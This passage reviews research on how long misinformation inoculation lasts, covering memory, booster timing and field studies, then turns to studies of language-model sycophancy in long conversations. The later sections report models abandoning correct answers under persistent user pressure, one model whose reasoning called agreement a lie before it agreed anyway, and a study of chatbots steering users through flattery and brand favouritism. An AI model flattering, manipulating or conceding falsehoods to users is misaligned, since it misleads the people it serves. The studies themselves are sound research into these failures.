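In a later series of 17 experiments, Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues found that the sleeper effect mostly emerged when people read the message before learning that its source was untrustworthy, and not when they learned this first. This gives some encouragement for inoculation, which also comes before the message. But the parallel is limited, because an inoculation may come weeks before the message rather than moments before.

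Research on corrections, which people read after seeing a false claim, gives the memory account its best support from outside inoculation research. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues in which people rated true and false statements, read corrections, and rated the statements again immediately and a month later. Belief in the false statements rose back towards its original level to the extent that people did not remember the correction. It never rose above that level, so repeating the falsehood to correct it did no lasting harm.

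In an earlier experiment, belief in corrected myths returned more after longer delays, and more among older adults than younger ones. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* attributes this to poorer memory for the corrections. Both findings come from comparing people or groups who also differed in other ways, so they have the same weakness as the mediation models. They apply more directly to issue-based inoculations than to technique-based ones, because a correction, like an issue-based inoculation, addresses one particular claim.

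The same research suggests that forgetting a correction can be worse than having no information, because the false version may come to mind instead, which memory researchers call interference. In studies that Wahlheim and colleagues review, people who did not remember a correction recalled fewer true details and more often gave the false ones. Interference could affect inoculated people who see the petition several times in the month after reading its refutation, since each encounter makes the claim more familiar. Capewell and colleagues found no interference from videos shown alongside an inoculation, but unrelated videos interfere with the lesson much less than a month of contrary claims would.

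How a reminder presents the false claim also affects memory. *Memory and belief updating following complete and partial reminders of fake news* compared reminders that repeated a false headline in full with partial ones that prompted people to recall the missing detail. Complete reminders led to more accurate memory when people had originally seen the headline twice, but partial reminders worked better when they had seen it only once. The best format for a booster may also vary from person to person, so two boosters with the same content could leave people differently prepared.

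### When to give a booster

If memory accounts for even part of the decline, research on forgetting should help with timing boosters. The German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the classic forgetting curve in 1885, after years of memorising lists of meaningless syllables and measuring how much effort he saved when he relearned them. The saving fell to about 58 percent after 20 minutes and 34 percent after a day, then more slowly to 21 percent after a month.

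People also quickly forget advertising unless they keep seeing it, according to a 1959 study by Herbert Zielske cited in Krugman (1965). Krugman suggested that people learn much of it as they would learn nonsense. A refutation that makes sense to its readers should fade from memory more slowly than a slogan or a list of syllables, though probably still faster at first than later.

A booster might simply restart the decay curve. If so, people would need to reread the climate text about every nine days, indefinitely, to keep at least half of the original effect, because protection roughly halved in the first eight or nine days. A single booster would work best just before the attack, but that would require knowing when the attack was coming.

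Research on spaced practice suggests that a well-timed review also slows later forgetting. People who study the same material twice usually remember it longer if they leave a gap between the sessions, and the best gap depends on how long they need to remember it. In 2008 Nicholas Cepeda and colleagues taught facts to more than 1,350 people, varied the gap before a review, and tested them up to a year after the review. For a test one week after the review, the best gap was about 20 to 40 percent of the week, or roughly two days. For a test one year after, it was 5 to 10 percent of the year, or 18 to 36 days.

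If resistance behaves like memory for facts, a health department that wants a booster to last a year should therefore wait three to five weeks before giving it. A booster on the second day would be wasted, and Pfau's group suspected that some early boosters were given too soon. The boosters in the 2025 experiments came eight or nine days after the first dose and about three weeks before the final test. That gap is fairly sensible by Cepeda's figures, so bad timing is unlikely to be the main reason most of them added so little.

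Apparently nobody has properly tested this advice on inoculation. A proper test would randomly vary the day of the booster while keeping the time from booster to attack constant. The 2018 experiment compared one booster with two, but the length of the delay varied along with the number of boosters. If Maertens and colleagues are right that repeated boosters would slow forgetting, the intervals could grow, perhaps from a week to a month and then to half a year, and long-term protection would take far fewer reminders than one every nine days.

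Their experiments can't show whether even one booster slows forgetting, because they tested boosted people only on day 29. A booster that restored memory without changing the rate of forgetting could produce the same score that day as one that slowed forgetting. Researchers would need to test separate boosted groups on at least two later dates, say three weeks and three months after the booster, and compare their decline with that of people who had a single dose.

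The testing effect also implies that a booster quiz should protect people for longer than a repeat of the lesson. Capewell and colleagues tested practice only on the day of the inoculation. Making the same comparison on day 10, with a quiz for some participants and the original video for others, would test this prediction and help to show what kind of memory matters. If the quiz improved discernment while both groups remembered the details of the video equally well, the benefit would have to come from practice in using the lesson.

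## 2024 to 2026: durability in elections, on social media and after talking with AI

In the 2025 experiments, researchers paid people to receive an inoculation and return for a test. Other studies, published between 2024 and 2026, followed people through an election campaign, on Instagram and Twitter, and during a month of conversations with a chatbot. These studies are closer to ordinary life, but several have weaker comparison groups, which makes it harder to tell how long an effect lasts.

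### Rumours before the 2024 US election

Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested an inoculation against rumours of election fraud on 4,293 registered voters in the United States in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*. They randomly assigned each voter one of five rumours, such as that the voter rolls are full of ineligible people. Some voters first read a warning and refutation written by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the others read an article about remote work. Everyone then read an article promoting their assigned rumour, adapted from the right-wing news site Breitbart.

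On a scale from 0 to 10, average belief in the rumour rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among inoculated voters. Adjusted for differences between the voters, the effect was 0.55 points. At the follow-up it was 0.17 points, which was 30 percent of the initial effect and still statistically significant. Linegar and colleagues put the delay at one week, but voters took the first survey between 7 and 14 August and the second between 21 and 26 August, so it could have been 7 to 19 days. Dropout was low, with 3,520 people (82 percent) taking the second survey, and inoculated voters were no more likely to drop out than the others.

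Inoculated voters read the Breitbart article minutes after the inoculation, and the wait came afterwards, so the 30 percent doesn't measure decay in the usual sense. If control voters gradually forgot the article and drifted back to their earlier opinions, the gap between the groups would close even if inoculated voters had forgotten nothing. The inoculation reduced the lasting damage from an article that people read on the same day, but this result doesn't show how well it would protect them from a new article two weeks later.

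Linegar and colleagues also asked voters how confident they were that ballots across the country would be counted accurately. Confidence fell in both groups after the article, but the inoculation reduced the fall by about 0.19 points. This benefit was no longer significant by the follow-up, although the researchers had predicted that it would last. They suggest that facts can rebut a particular rumour but can't reduce a more ingrained distrust of elections.

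The two effects may instead have faded at the same rate from different starting points. If the effect on confidence had also shrunk to 30 percent of its initial size, it would have been about 0.06 points, too small for this study to detect reliably.

### Five months on Instagram

*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer follow-up. In February 2025, the researchers ran a 19-second advertisement on Instagram that reached 375,597 British users aged 18 to 34. It warned about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Users later saw a one-question poll asking whether another headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma.

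| Time since the advertisement | Watched at least half | Control group | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 days | 59.6% correct (403 people) | 38.2% correct (403 people) | 21.4 points |
| 5 months | 66.4% correct (244 people) | 44.0% correct (432 people) | 22.4 points |

At most about 1 percent of users answered the first poll, so the people who answered in July were probably different from those who answered in February. Practice on an earlier test is therefore unlikely to explain the lasting lead.

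The makeup of the groups is a better explanation for the flat result over five months. The treated group had chosen to watch at least half of the advertisement, as about 12 percent of those it reached did. The control group was made up of users born in April, July or October, who hadn't seen it, and many of them would have swiped past. People who stop to watch a video about manipulation may already be better than average at recognising it. That advantage wouldn't fade over five months, so self-selection would produce a flat result. Treated users also clicked a link for more information roughly three times as often as the control group, and that ratio was nearly the same in July as in February.

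Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge the self-selection and explain that Instagram's advertising tools don't allow true random assignment. They polled only people who had watched half the video because including everyone who scrolled past would have diluted the effect. They could have made the comparison fairer by showing control users an unrelated advertisement and polling only those who watched half of it. In an earlier randomised study on YouTube, inoculation videos improved recognition by only about 5 to 10 percent within a day. The platforms and videos differed, but the smaller effect is another reason to doubt that the whole 21 points came from 19 seconds of video.

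### What people share

Recognising fearmongering in a poll is easier than resisting the urge to share it. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) tried to measure sharing directly through two Twitter campaigns in September 2021 and September 2022. They targeted 967,640 users with either a 30-second inoculation video about emotional language or a control video, then tracked what those users posted.

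The researchers found no meaningful change. In the 2021 campaign, about 0.47 percent of the tweets with links in each group pointed to an unreliable site. But because of Twitter's privacy rules, the advertisements targeted only about 30 percent of the users on the researchers' lists, and only about a quarter of those saw a video. At most 7.5 percent of the sample had therefore seen a video, and nobody knew which users those were. If the video had led its viewers to share 20 percent fewer unreliable links, the figure for the whole group would have dropped only from 0.47 to about 0.463 percent.

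A follow-up survey after the 2021 campaign drew only 68 valid responses. The researchers planned another follow-up but had to abandon it when the remaining money in their Twitter advertising account disappeared overnight.

Roozenbeek and colleagues compared retweets in the 2022 data before and after the campaign began, using periods that ranged from one hour to the whole study. Depending on the period, the video appeared to increase the sharing of some emotions, reduce it, or do almost nothing. These effects were most likely noise, because the data included so few viewers. A researcher who chose the period after seeing the results could have reported an effect lasting several hours or several days. Roozenbeek and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how long the effect should last and keeping to that period.

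### When the comparison group catches up

*Countering Antisemitic Manipulation Online*, published in 2026 by PERIL, an American research group that studies extremism, followed 2,394 adults for about a month. Some watched a short video that used Holocaust denial to illustrate manufactured doubt, the tactic of raising misleading questions to undermine settled facts. The others watched nothing. All then tried to identify the tactic in a post unrelated to antisemitism.

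| Time of test | Watched a video | Did not watch | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after | 72% correct | 43% correct | 29 points |
| About 2 weeks | 72% correct | 58% correct | 14 points |
| About 4½ weeks | 75% correct | 63% correct | 12 points |

By the end, the protective effect had decayed to about 41 percent of the viewers' original lead. The viewers' scores never fell, but the lead shrank because people who hadn't watched a video improved by 20 points.

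Practice is a plausible reason, because participants answered the same kind of question three times and the control group may have learned what to look for. Practice may also have acted as a booster for the viewers, as it perhaps did in the first *Bad News* experiment. The viewers could have forgotten part of the lesson and relearned it from the tests, or forgotten nothing. Dropout could also have raised both groups' averages if the least interested people left, and PERIL doesn't report how many came back.

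To find out, PERIL would have to give some viewers and non-viewers their only test after four and a half weeks. The study of the vaccine game *Bad Vaxx* used a similar design, testing each player only once.

PERIL suggests that occasional booster videos could make the effect last, but didn't test any. Another video would have little to restore if viewers had kept their skill on their own, while a short quiz would be the more promising booster if taking the tests had maintained it.

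After four and a half weeks, the 57 percent of viewers who couldn't recall the video still recognised the tactic better than people who had never seen one. This suggests that asking people whether they remember the video is a poor way to decide who needs a booster. Protection could still depend on memory, because a person can remember a rule without remembering where she learned it.

Two of PERIL's other results affect what a booster should contain. A 20-second version with an AI-generated presenter taught the tactic well at first, but its effect was less durable. A video about "collective blame", the claim that all Jews are responsible for the Israeli government's actions, made the claim seem slightly more credible to viewers, and a retest confirmed this effect. Showing such a video again as a booster could repeat the harm.

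In *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations*, Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) tested short videos on more than 19,000 people aged 45 and over, about three months after an advertising campaign had used the same videos. Participants rated posts straight after watching, so the main results don't show how long the effect lasts. But about 400 of them said they had already seen their video online, so they had in effect received a first dose and a booster.

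People who reported seeing the video twice were more confident than first-time viewers but generally worse at detecting manipulation. Biddlestone and colleagues take this as a reason to give people boosters, which is odd given the worse performance of those who reported a second viewing. The result is probably weak evidence for or against boosters, because people weren't randomly assigned to see the campaign and some may have wrongly believed that they recognised the video.

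### Help in the moment and a retained skill

Unlike a video, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for believing something. In an earlier study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a chatbot durably reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked whether people also learn to judge new claims for themselves, in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*.

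Participants came to three sessions, two weeks apart. In each one they judged four news headlines with images as real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. The researchers instructed the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o with web search, to persuade people towards the right answer. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks, which left 67.

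With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. The gain didn't carry over to items that people judged alone:

| When people judged items alone | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| At the start of a session, before using the chatbot | −6.8 points (p = .127) |
| At the end of a session, after using the chatbot | −15.3 points (p < .001) |

Start-of-session scores are the better test of retained skill, because two weeks had passed since the last conversation. They show no sign of learning, and their small decline could be due to chance. The larger decline in end-of-session scores came almost entirely from fake items. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help may damage people's ability to detect misinformation over time. That goes further than their evidence, because every participant used the chatbot. By the third session people may have been bored or tired, or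 the later items may have been harder, and only a group that judged the same items without a chatbot could rule out these explanations.

The absence of learning is easier to believe. Studies of durability can miss the difference between getting help from a chatbot and retaining a skill. A chatbot that points out Charles Darwin's signature on the climate petition protects a reader while she consults it, even if she remembers nothing afterwards. She has retained a skill if she can still check an unfamiliar petition alone some weeks later. Costello's conversations changed beliefs about claims that people had discussed, so even a lasting effect there needn't involve a new skill. Perhaps a chatbot that taught people how to check a claim would do better than one that argued for an answer. In an exploratory analysis, guiding questions from the chatbot were correlated with higher unaided accuracy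 on fake items at the start of sessions, but this doesn't show that the questions improved accuracy.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes tried to steer them, for example through flattery or by favouring a brand. Without any protection, people went along with the manipulative recommendations 71.7 percent of the time. Warnings that appeared as the manipulation happened cut this to 53.7 percent. Briefing people beforehand, as an inoculation does, brought no significant reduction, though each of the five groups had only about 30 people.

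The warnings worked without making people any more likely to flag manipulation themselves. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance during the tasks, so we can't infer from their result what people would do once the warnings stopped. That may not matter for someone who always has the tool switched on, but their protection would then depend on the tool being available and accurate, and a memory booster would be irrelevant.

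### Friends as boosters

Krishna and Christakis (2025), in *Countering the Forgetting of Novel Health Information with 'Social Boosting'*, propose that conversations with friends can serve as reminders. These conversations are free, whereas boosters cost money to design and deliver. Someone who explains a lesson to a friend has to recall and organize it, and the friend may correct or add to it.

Their evidence comes from villages in western Honduras, where health workers visited households for up to 22 months to teach them about pregnancy and baby care. The visits addressed harmful local beliefs but weren't an inoculation. At least four months after the visits ended, the researchers tested 3,910 people who had received them. Correct knowledge of how to treat a child's diarrhoea was about 8 points higher than in untreated villages among those with two friends or fewer, and about 18 points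 higher among those with three or more.

The workers had also taught two riddles that nobody in the villages had heard before, which makes the riddles a cleaner measure of what people learned from the visits. Krishna and Christakis report that each additional friend raised the likelihood of answering the umbilical-cord riddle correctly by 27.8 percent. This is a rise in the odds, which is larger than the rise in the probability. The figure may also correspond to more than one additional friend. The same model has a coefficient of −0.742 for age, and if that applied to each year, the odds of a correct answer would halve with every birthday. The numbers would make more sense if the researchers had standardised age and friendship.

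The association doesn't show that conversation slowed forgetting, because the researchers counted friendships and didn't record whether anyone discussed the lessons. Sociable people may have paid more attention during the visits, and without a test straight after the teaching, the researchers couldn't tell better learning from better retention. Some people may also have learned an answer from a neighbour later. About a third of the people initially surveyed in the treated villages were missing from the final survey, most often because they had moved away.

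The idea fits both the Hungarian programme in which students explained what they had learned to an older relative and the finding that attitudes last longer in people who expect to pass a message on. A simple, direct test would be to inoculate all participants, ask a random half to explain the lesson to a friend ten days later, and test both halves after a month. Researchers would also have to check what the friends said, because a friend who believes the rumour could undo the lesson.

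### Better discernment or more distrust

A long-lasting effect would be undesirable if inoculation mainly makes people distrust everything they read. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, and concluded that the games had made players more inclined to call any news false without making them better at telling true from false.

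Their argument rests on signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability from her readiness to raise the alarm. It starts from the share of manipulative posts that she flags, called hits, and the share of honest posts that she flags, called false alarms. One measure of ability is:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and *d′* is not the same as the effect size *d*. An invented example shows why the calculation matters:

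| | Manipulative posts flagged | Honest posts flagged | Difference | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a game | 30% | 5% | 25 points | 1.1 |
| After a game | 60% | 19% | 41 points | 1.1 |

This player is no better at telling the posts apart, only more willing to flag them. Yet her discernment has gone up by 16 points if a researcher calculates it as a simple difference. Many inoculation studies score discernment in roughly this way, so improved scores are not enough to dismiss the objection.

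Simchon and colleagues also used signal detection theory, so their meta-analysis of 33 experiments addresses the objection directly. They found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general. Two of the researchers, Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, have helped develop such inoculations, but the pooled data are much broader than those of a few game studies and so provide stronger evidence about the average effect.

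Individual inoculations can still cause errors. In the 12 EU countries, viewers rated honest posts no more manipulative than the control group did, and they became more willing to share them. But when asked to identify the technique in a post, with "none of the above" as an option, viewers more often named a technique in honest posts that didn't use any. For the three 50-second videos, this error increased by a *d* of 0.13 to 0.20, while correct answers on manipulative posts improved by 0.21 to 0.36. Biddlestone and colleagues attribute the error to unfamiliar techniques among the answer options, which may have confused people. Another possibility is that people who have just learned a technique tend to see it where it is absent.

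Neither the reanalysis nor the meta-analysis establishes what remains after a long delay. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham asked whether games improve ability at all, and the meta-analysis's average over 33 experiments doesn't track ability and suspicion separately from week to week. The two could fade at different speeds. If suspicion faded first, people would flag fewer manipulative posts after a month and seem to have lost protection, even though they could still tell manipulative posts from honest ones as well as before. If ability faded first, they would still flag plenty of manipulative posts, but also too many honest ones.

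The longer studies give only weak evidence on whether inoculation leaves people with lasting discernment or general distrust. Inoculated American voters were more confident in the vote count than the control group at first and showed no significant difference later, whereas general distrust should have made them less confident. The Instagram poll offered two manipulation techniques as answers, so suspicion alone wouldn't have helped anyone choose correctly, but it included no honest headline. Roozenbeek and colleagues describe a less encouraging case, in which people who took a quiz about spotting internet trolls retweeted less of everything on Twitter for a week. That looks more like lasting caution than discernment.

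## 2023 to 2026: how a model's resistance to unsound argument holds up in long conversations

Rani and colleagues had a chatbot argue people towards the right answer. People also argue with chatbots, sometimes for false claims, and a model that starts with a correct answer may drop it after enough objections. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The model's weights don't change during the conversation, so the cause must be the text that has built up.

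### Twenty-five turns with a mistaken user

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a simulated user insist to DeepSeek V4 Pro that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors in the road. The model correctly answered that the sensors detect metal electromagnetically, and it still maintained that answer fully on the ninth turn (a turn is one user message and one reply). On the twelfth turn, it agreed with the user. In its reasoning before that reply, it had called agreement a lie and planned to add a correction, but the reply contained none.

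Each model went through 200 conversations like this. Half began with a question based on a false assumption, and half with a request for advice based on a stereotype. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, who never conceded and had to make a new one-sentence argument each time. After every reply, a judge, also Claude Sonnet 5, scored how firmly the model held its position. The conversation ended when the model stated the false claim as its own view, or after 25 turns.

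The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each of the four commercial models had given way.

| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | 10 turns | 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 | 41 | 54 | 62 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 | 30 | 46 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 | 9 | 15 | 21 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

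The figures for false assumptions include 2 to 8 conversations per model in which the first answer already failed to give the correct position.

Models resisted pressure better on stereotypes than on facts. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because developers already train models not to endorse stereotypes, but don't similarly train them to keep to a fact when a user persists. That is plausible, though the scoring also made the models look more resistant on stereotypes. One reply advised a traveller to act as if everyone in a country were out to get them, but it didn't count as giving way because it didn't assert the stereotype itself.

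A human annotator agreed with the judge on 88 of 100 replies. Because the judge rules on each conversation up to 25 times, even a low error rate matters. If it wrongly declared a collapse in 1 percent of replies, a model that never gave way would still appear to do so in 22 percent of conversations. False alarms appear to have been rarer than that, at least on stereotypes, where the judge marked none of GPT-5.6 Terra's roughly 500 replies in the first five turns as a collapse.

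Earlier tests were shorter and less flexible. In 2023 the FlipFlop experiment found that a single "Are you sure?" lowered models' accuracy by 5 to 25 percent, and *The Earth is Flat because...* tried to talk models out of correct facts over several messages. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) introduced SYCON-Bench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations, with measures of how soon and how often a model flips. *TRUTH DECAY* (Liu, Akalin and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of sycophantic bias in extended dialogues.

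When Tang and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with SYCON-Bench's fixed scripts, it gave way on 20 percent of the false assumptions within five turns, compared with 50 percent when the simulated user adapted to its replies. When a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, played the user, the 25-turn collapse rate fell from 92 to 75 percent. The collapse rate therefore depends on the persuader as well as the model, and a low rate against a fixed script is weak evidence that the model would resist a determined human.

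### Whether resistance keeps falling

Each conversation ended at the first collapse, so the collapse rate could only rise. The risk of collapse at each new challenge, among conversations in which the model still held its position, is more informative. The table pools the four commercial models' results on false assumptions.

| Turns | Still holding at the start | Gave way during these turns | Approximate risk per challenge |
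|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 381 | 149 | 12% |
| 6 to 10 | 232 | 108 | 12% |
| 11 to 15 | 124 | 28 | 5% |
| 16 to 20 | 96 | 13 | 3% |
| 21 to 25 | 83 | 11 | 3% |

The risk that a model would give up its position stayed the same for ten turns and then fell to a quarter of that level. The models gave up their weakest positions early, so the later turns mostly involve questions on which they were firm from the start. The drop therefore doesn't show that models become firmer as an argument goes on. Even in those later turns, the risk did not reach zero.

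*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, compared different kinds of conversational pressure. Nine models judged whether texts were, for example, harmful, toxic or written by AI. The researchers then challenged each verdict ten times, either repeating one kind of objection or having another model write a new argument in response to each reply. The table shows the share of verdicts that had changed, averaged over yes-or-no judgements and judgements on a five-point scale.

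| Type of pressure | After 1 challenge | After 10 challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 7% | 20% |
| A counterargument | 13% | 17% |
| An appeal to expert authority | 14% | 19% |
| A claim that other reviewers all disagree | 27% | 42% |
| New arguments from an adaptive persuader | 20% | 50% |

Mild doubt, the counterargument and the appeal to authority had nearly all their effect by the second turn. The claim about other reviewers had the strongest immediate effect, but it levelled off around the fourth turn. Only the adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts to the end. So resistance drops early and then settles if the user repeats herself, but keeps falling if she finds new arguments. A test that only repeats the same pushback can therefore make a model look stable when it is not.

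The researchers deliberately chose borderline texts, which exaggerates some of these figures. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that fixed pressure changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the adaptive persuader succeeded about as often as it had on the borderline texts.

Models' rankings also vary between tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the three firmest of the nine judges, but it gave way more than any other commercial model in the *SPINE* conversations. A model that sticks to its verdict on a toxic post may not stick to a fact about traffic lights.

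Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that models generally settle at a level instead of drifting further and further. In one of their tasks, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for a more conversational tone and then for a personal anecdote. They gave the same conversation to GPT-4.1 as a reference and measured how far the two models' probabilities for the next words diverged. They then fitted a line to the changes from one turn to the next:

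change in divergence = *a* + *b* × current divergence

If *b* is negative, high divergence tends to fall, and the expected change is zero when divergence equals −*a*/*b*. For Llama 3.1 8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so divergence would settle at about 20.4.

The value of *b* will be close to −1 whenever scores vary randomly around a fixed average, because an ordinary score usually follows an unusually high one. For two of the three models, the estimates without reminders were −0.96 and −1.05. The results fit a steady level over eight turns, but they don't establish that a force pulls the model back, which is how Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative *b*. Closeness to GPT-4.1 is also different from resistance, since a model could settle at a level where it agrees with everything the user says.

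### When a changed answer is not a failure

A model should resist unsound arguments but still accept correction from a user who is right. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) scores these two abilities separately, whereas many earlier benchmarks counted any change of answer as giving in. In one example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. The model should keep saying that the intent is unproven if she merely insists, but change its mind if she produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it. *FIGS* also criticises the *SPINE* conversations as near-continuous cross-examination, and its own simulated users push back more gently over five messages.

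How a model responds to pushback seems to depend on whether it has room to reason. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model could not finish its reasoning, sycophancy and self-correction behaved as if both came from a single tendency to change the answer. When it could write a full reply, pushback led it to correct wrong answers more often than to give up right ones.

That appears to conflict with *Jagged Judges*, in which 56 to 63 percent of verdict changes under fixed pressure, and 70 percent under adaptive pressure, moved away from the correct label. Part of the explanation may be that six of the nine judges ran without extended reasoning. The three that used it kept the most verdicts, although they differed from the others in many other ways. The fixed-pressure figures are also compatible with pushback that makes judges change verdicts at random, since a judge that is right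 on 60 percent of yes-or-no items would then make 60 percent of its changes for the worse.

Moral verdicts are especially easy to change. *Who Flips?* (2026) challenged models' correct answers with plausible but wrong arguments and found that the models were more likely to flip in moral disputes than in mathematics. Van Nuenen (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgements of everyday dilemmas from four models. In 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, verdicts withstood superficial changes to the text but flipped when the same conflict was told from another point of view, even though no one had argued with the models. In a long moral dispute, a user usually both retells the story and presses for agreement, so a changed verdict could be a response to either.

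### Why a model gives way while its weights stay fixed

One explanation is that early instructions get crowded out. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to decide how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. In a standard design, each piece *i* gets a score *s*, and its weight is

weight of *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) ÷ sum of exp(*s*ⱼ) over all pieces *j*

Attention weights add up to 1, so each new message reduces the share left for earlier ones. If all scores were equal, a 500-word instruction would get 83 percent of the attention in a 600-word context but only 8 percent in a 6,000-word one. A trained model can offset this by giving instructions higher scores.

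Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, and proposed fading attention as a contributing cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026). Length is unlikely to be the main problem over ten turns, because repeated objections in *Jagged Judges* also lengthened the conversation but changed few further verdicts.

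Models also don't usually lose access to the information. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continued the conversation without mentioning it. When a model broke the rule, they asked it in a copy of the conversation what the rule was, and it could still state the rule in 70 of 79 cases. In another test, after 50 turns, models recalled every numerical rule but followed only 79 percent of them. Those failures all involved counting within the reply, so they may reflect difficulty with counting more than fading resistance.

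Zhu and Yuan's exact scores need some caution because one of their tables gives GPT-5.4-mini 98.4 percent overall, while another gives it category scores that average 89. They found that, on average, the share of successful replies barely fell, from 90.9 percent at turn 3 to 90.0 percent at turn 12.

Tang and colleagues found something similar in arguments. In the four models whose reasoning they could read, the reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 percent of the collapses they analysed, depending on the model and type of question. The closest parallel in people is someone who scores well on a memory test but doesn't use the lesson when reading a misleading post. The parallel is loose, because the DeepSeek model did use the correct fact in its reasoning and still wrote a reply that contradicted it.

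Another explanation is that the user's claims influence the model and that this influence accumulates. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) tested the sentence "I think the answer is X", where X was wrong. Trained chat models followed it on 12 to 52 percent of the items they knew when it accompanied the question. They followed it on 61 to 100 percent of items when it was a reply to the model's own answer. The second range also includes items the models knew less well, which accounts for some of the gap.

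*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) searched a model for the components that carry the user's opinion. Of the ten most influential, eight were the same whether the user gave the opinion with the question or after the model had answered. This suggests that pushback works through largely the same components as an opinion in the opening message. Neither study added claims one by one over a long conversation, so neither tested whether their effects accumulate.

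A model's earlier replies also influence it, because each reply becomes part of the context for the next. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, isolated this effect in 22 open models, using pairs of conversations that differed in one word, the model's Yes or No to a question such as whether chess is a sport. The model then answered a different question, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby, and Armstrong measured how much the planted answer changed the odds of a Yes.

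The planted answers shifted the later ones. Armstrong removed most of this effect by suppressing one pattern of internal activity common to all topics, which left at most 17 percent of the effect in any model. Suppressing a random pattern left most of the effect in place. This is good causal evidence that a model's earlier words affect its later ones, although sometimes in the opposite direction, so that an earlier Yes made a later Yes less likely.

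Armstrong's conversations don't show that one small concession leads to a larger one, because they had only two questions and no user pushing for agreement. In the *SPINE* conversations, a drop in the firmness of a model's replies did not reliably predict a later collapse, which counts against the idea that concessions simply build on one another. Researchers could test this idea directly by replacing a model's concession with a firm reply and comparing how the two versions of the conversation continue.

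The subject of a conversation may matter more than its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) analysed 15,000 user messages and measured how far each model's internal activity moved away from its usual assistant character after each message. Models tended to stay in character after bounded tasks and how-to questions, and to drift after emotional disclosures and demands that they reflect on their own nature. In the *SPINE* conversations, models' positions weakened on 44 percent of turns with an emotional appeal and 20 percent of turns with a fallacious argument. Both findings are correlations. The simulated user in *SPINE* chose its own tactics, and it may have made emotional appeals more often when the model's position was already weakening.

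### Reminders as boosters

The closest equivalent to a booster within a conversation is a reminder that repeats the original instructions near the end of the context. Leins and colleagues tested reminders in role-play. Four models played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. The same four models rated the symptoms the student displayed on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

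Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 14 replies, so most of the character had disappeared by the end. The score fell by roughly 8 points between the fourth and eighth messages, then by about 2.4 points every four messages, with no sign of levelling off.

| Reminder | Reduction in the later rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its character | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
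| The full character description again | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| An instruction about the particular behaviour that had changed | 87% | 18.9 |

The ranges cover two reminder schedules. Some conversations had three reminders at fixed points, while others had a reminder whenever the score had moved too far. The second schedule worked no better overall than the first, and it required constant monitoring.

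The gains faded between reminders. Where the fixed schedule repeated the full description, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points over stretches with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over stretches without one, although the stretches without one include the steep early decline. The gains faded partly because the software showed the model each reminder for only one reply and then deleted it. The reminder could then help later replies only through what the model had written in that reply, whereas a human booster leaves a memory.

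The 87 percent figure is impressive, but the same ratings guided the tailored instructions and measured their success. The model that wrote the instructions was given the student's ratings on all 18 symptoms, including which symptoms had moved furthest from their starting level. The instructions may have restored the whole character, or mainly the behaviours on the checklist, much as rewatching the original inoculation video may have prepared people for the memory test without improving their discernment.

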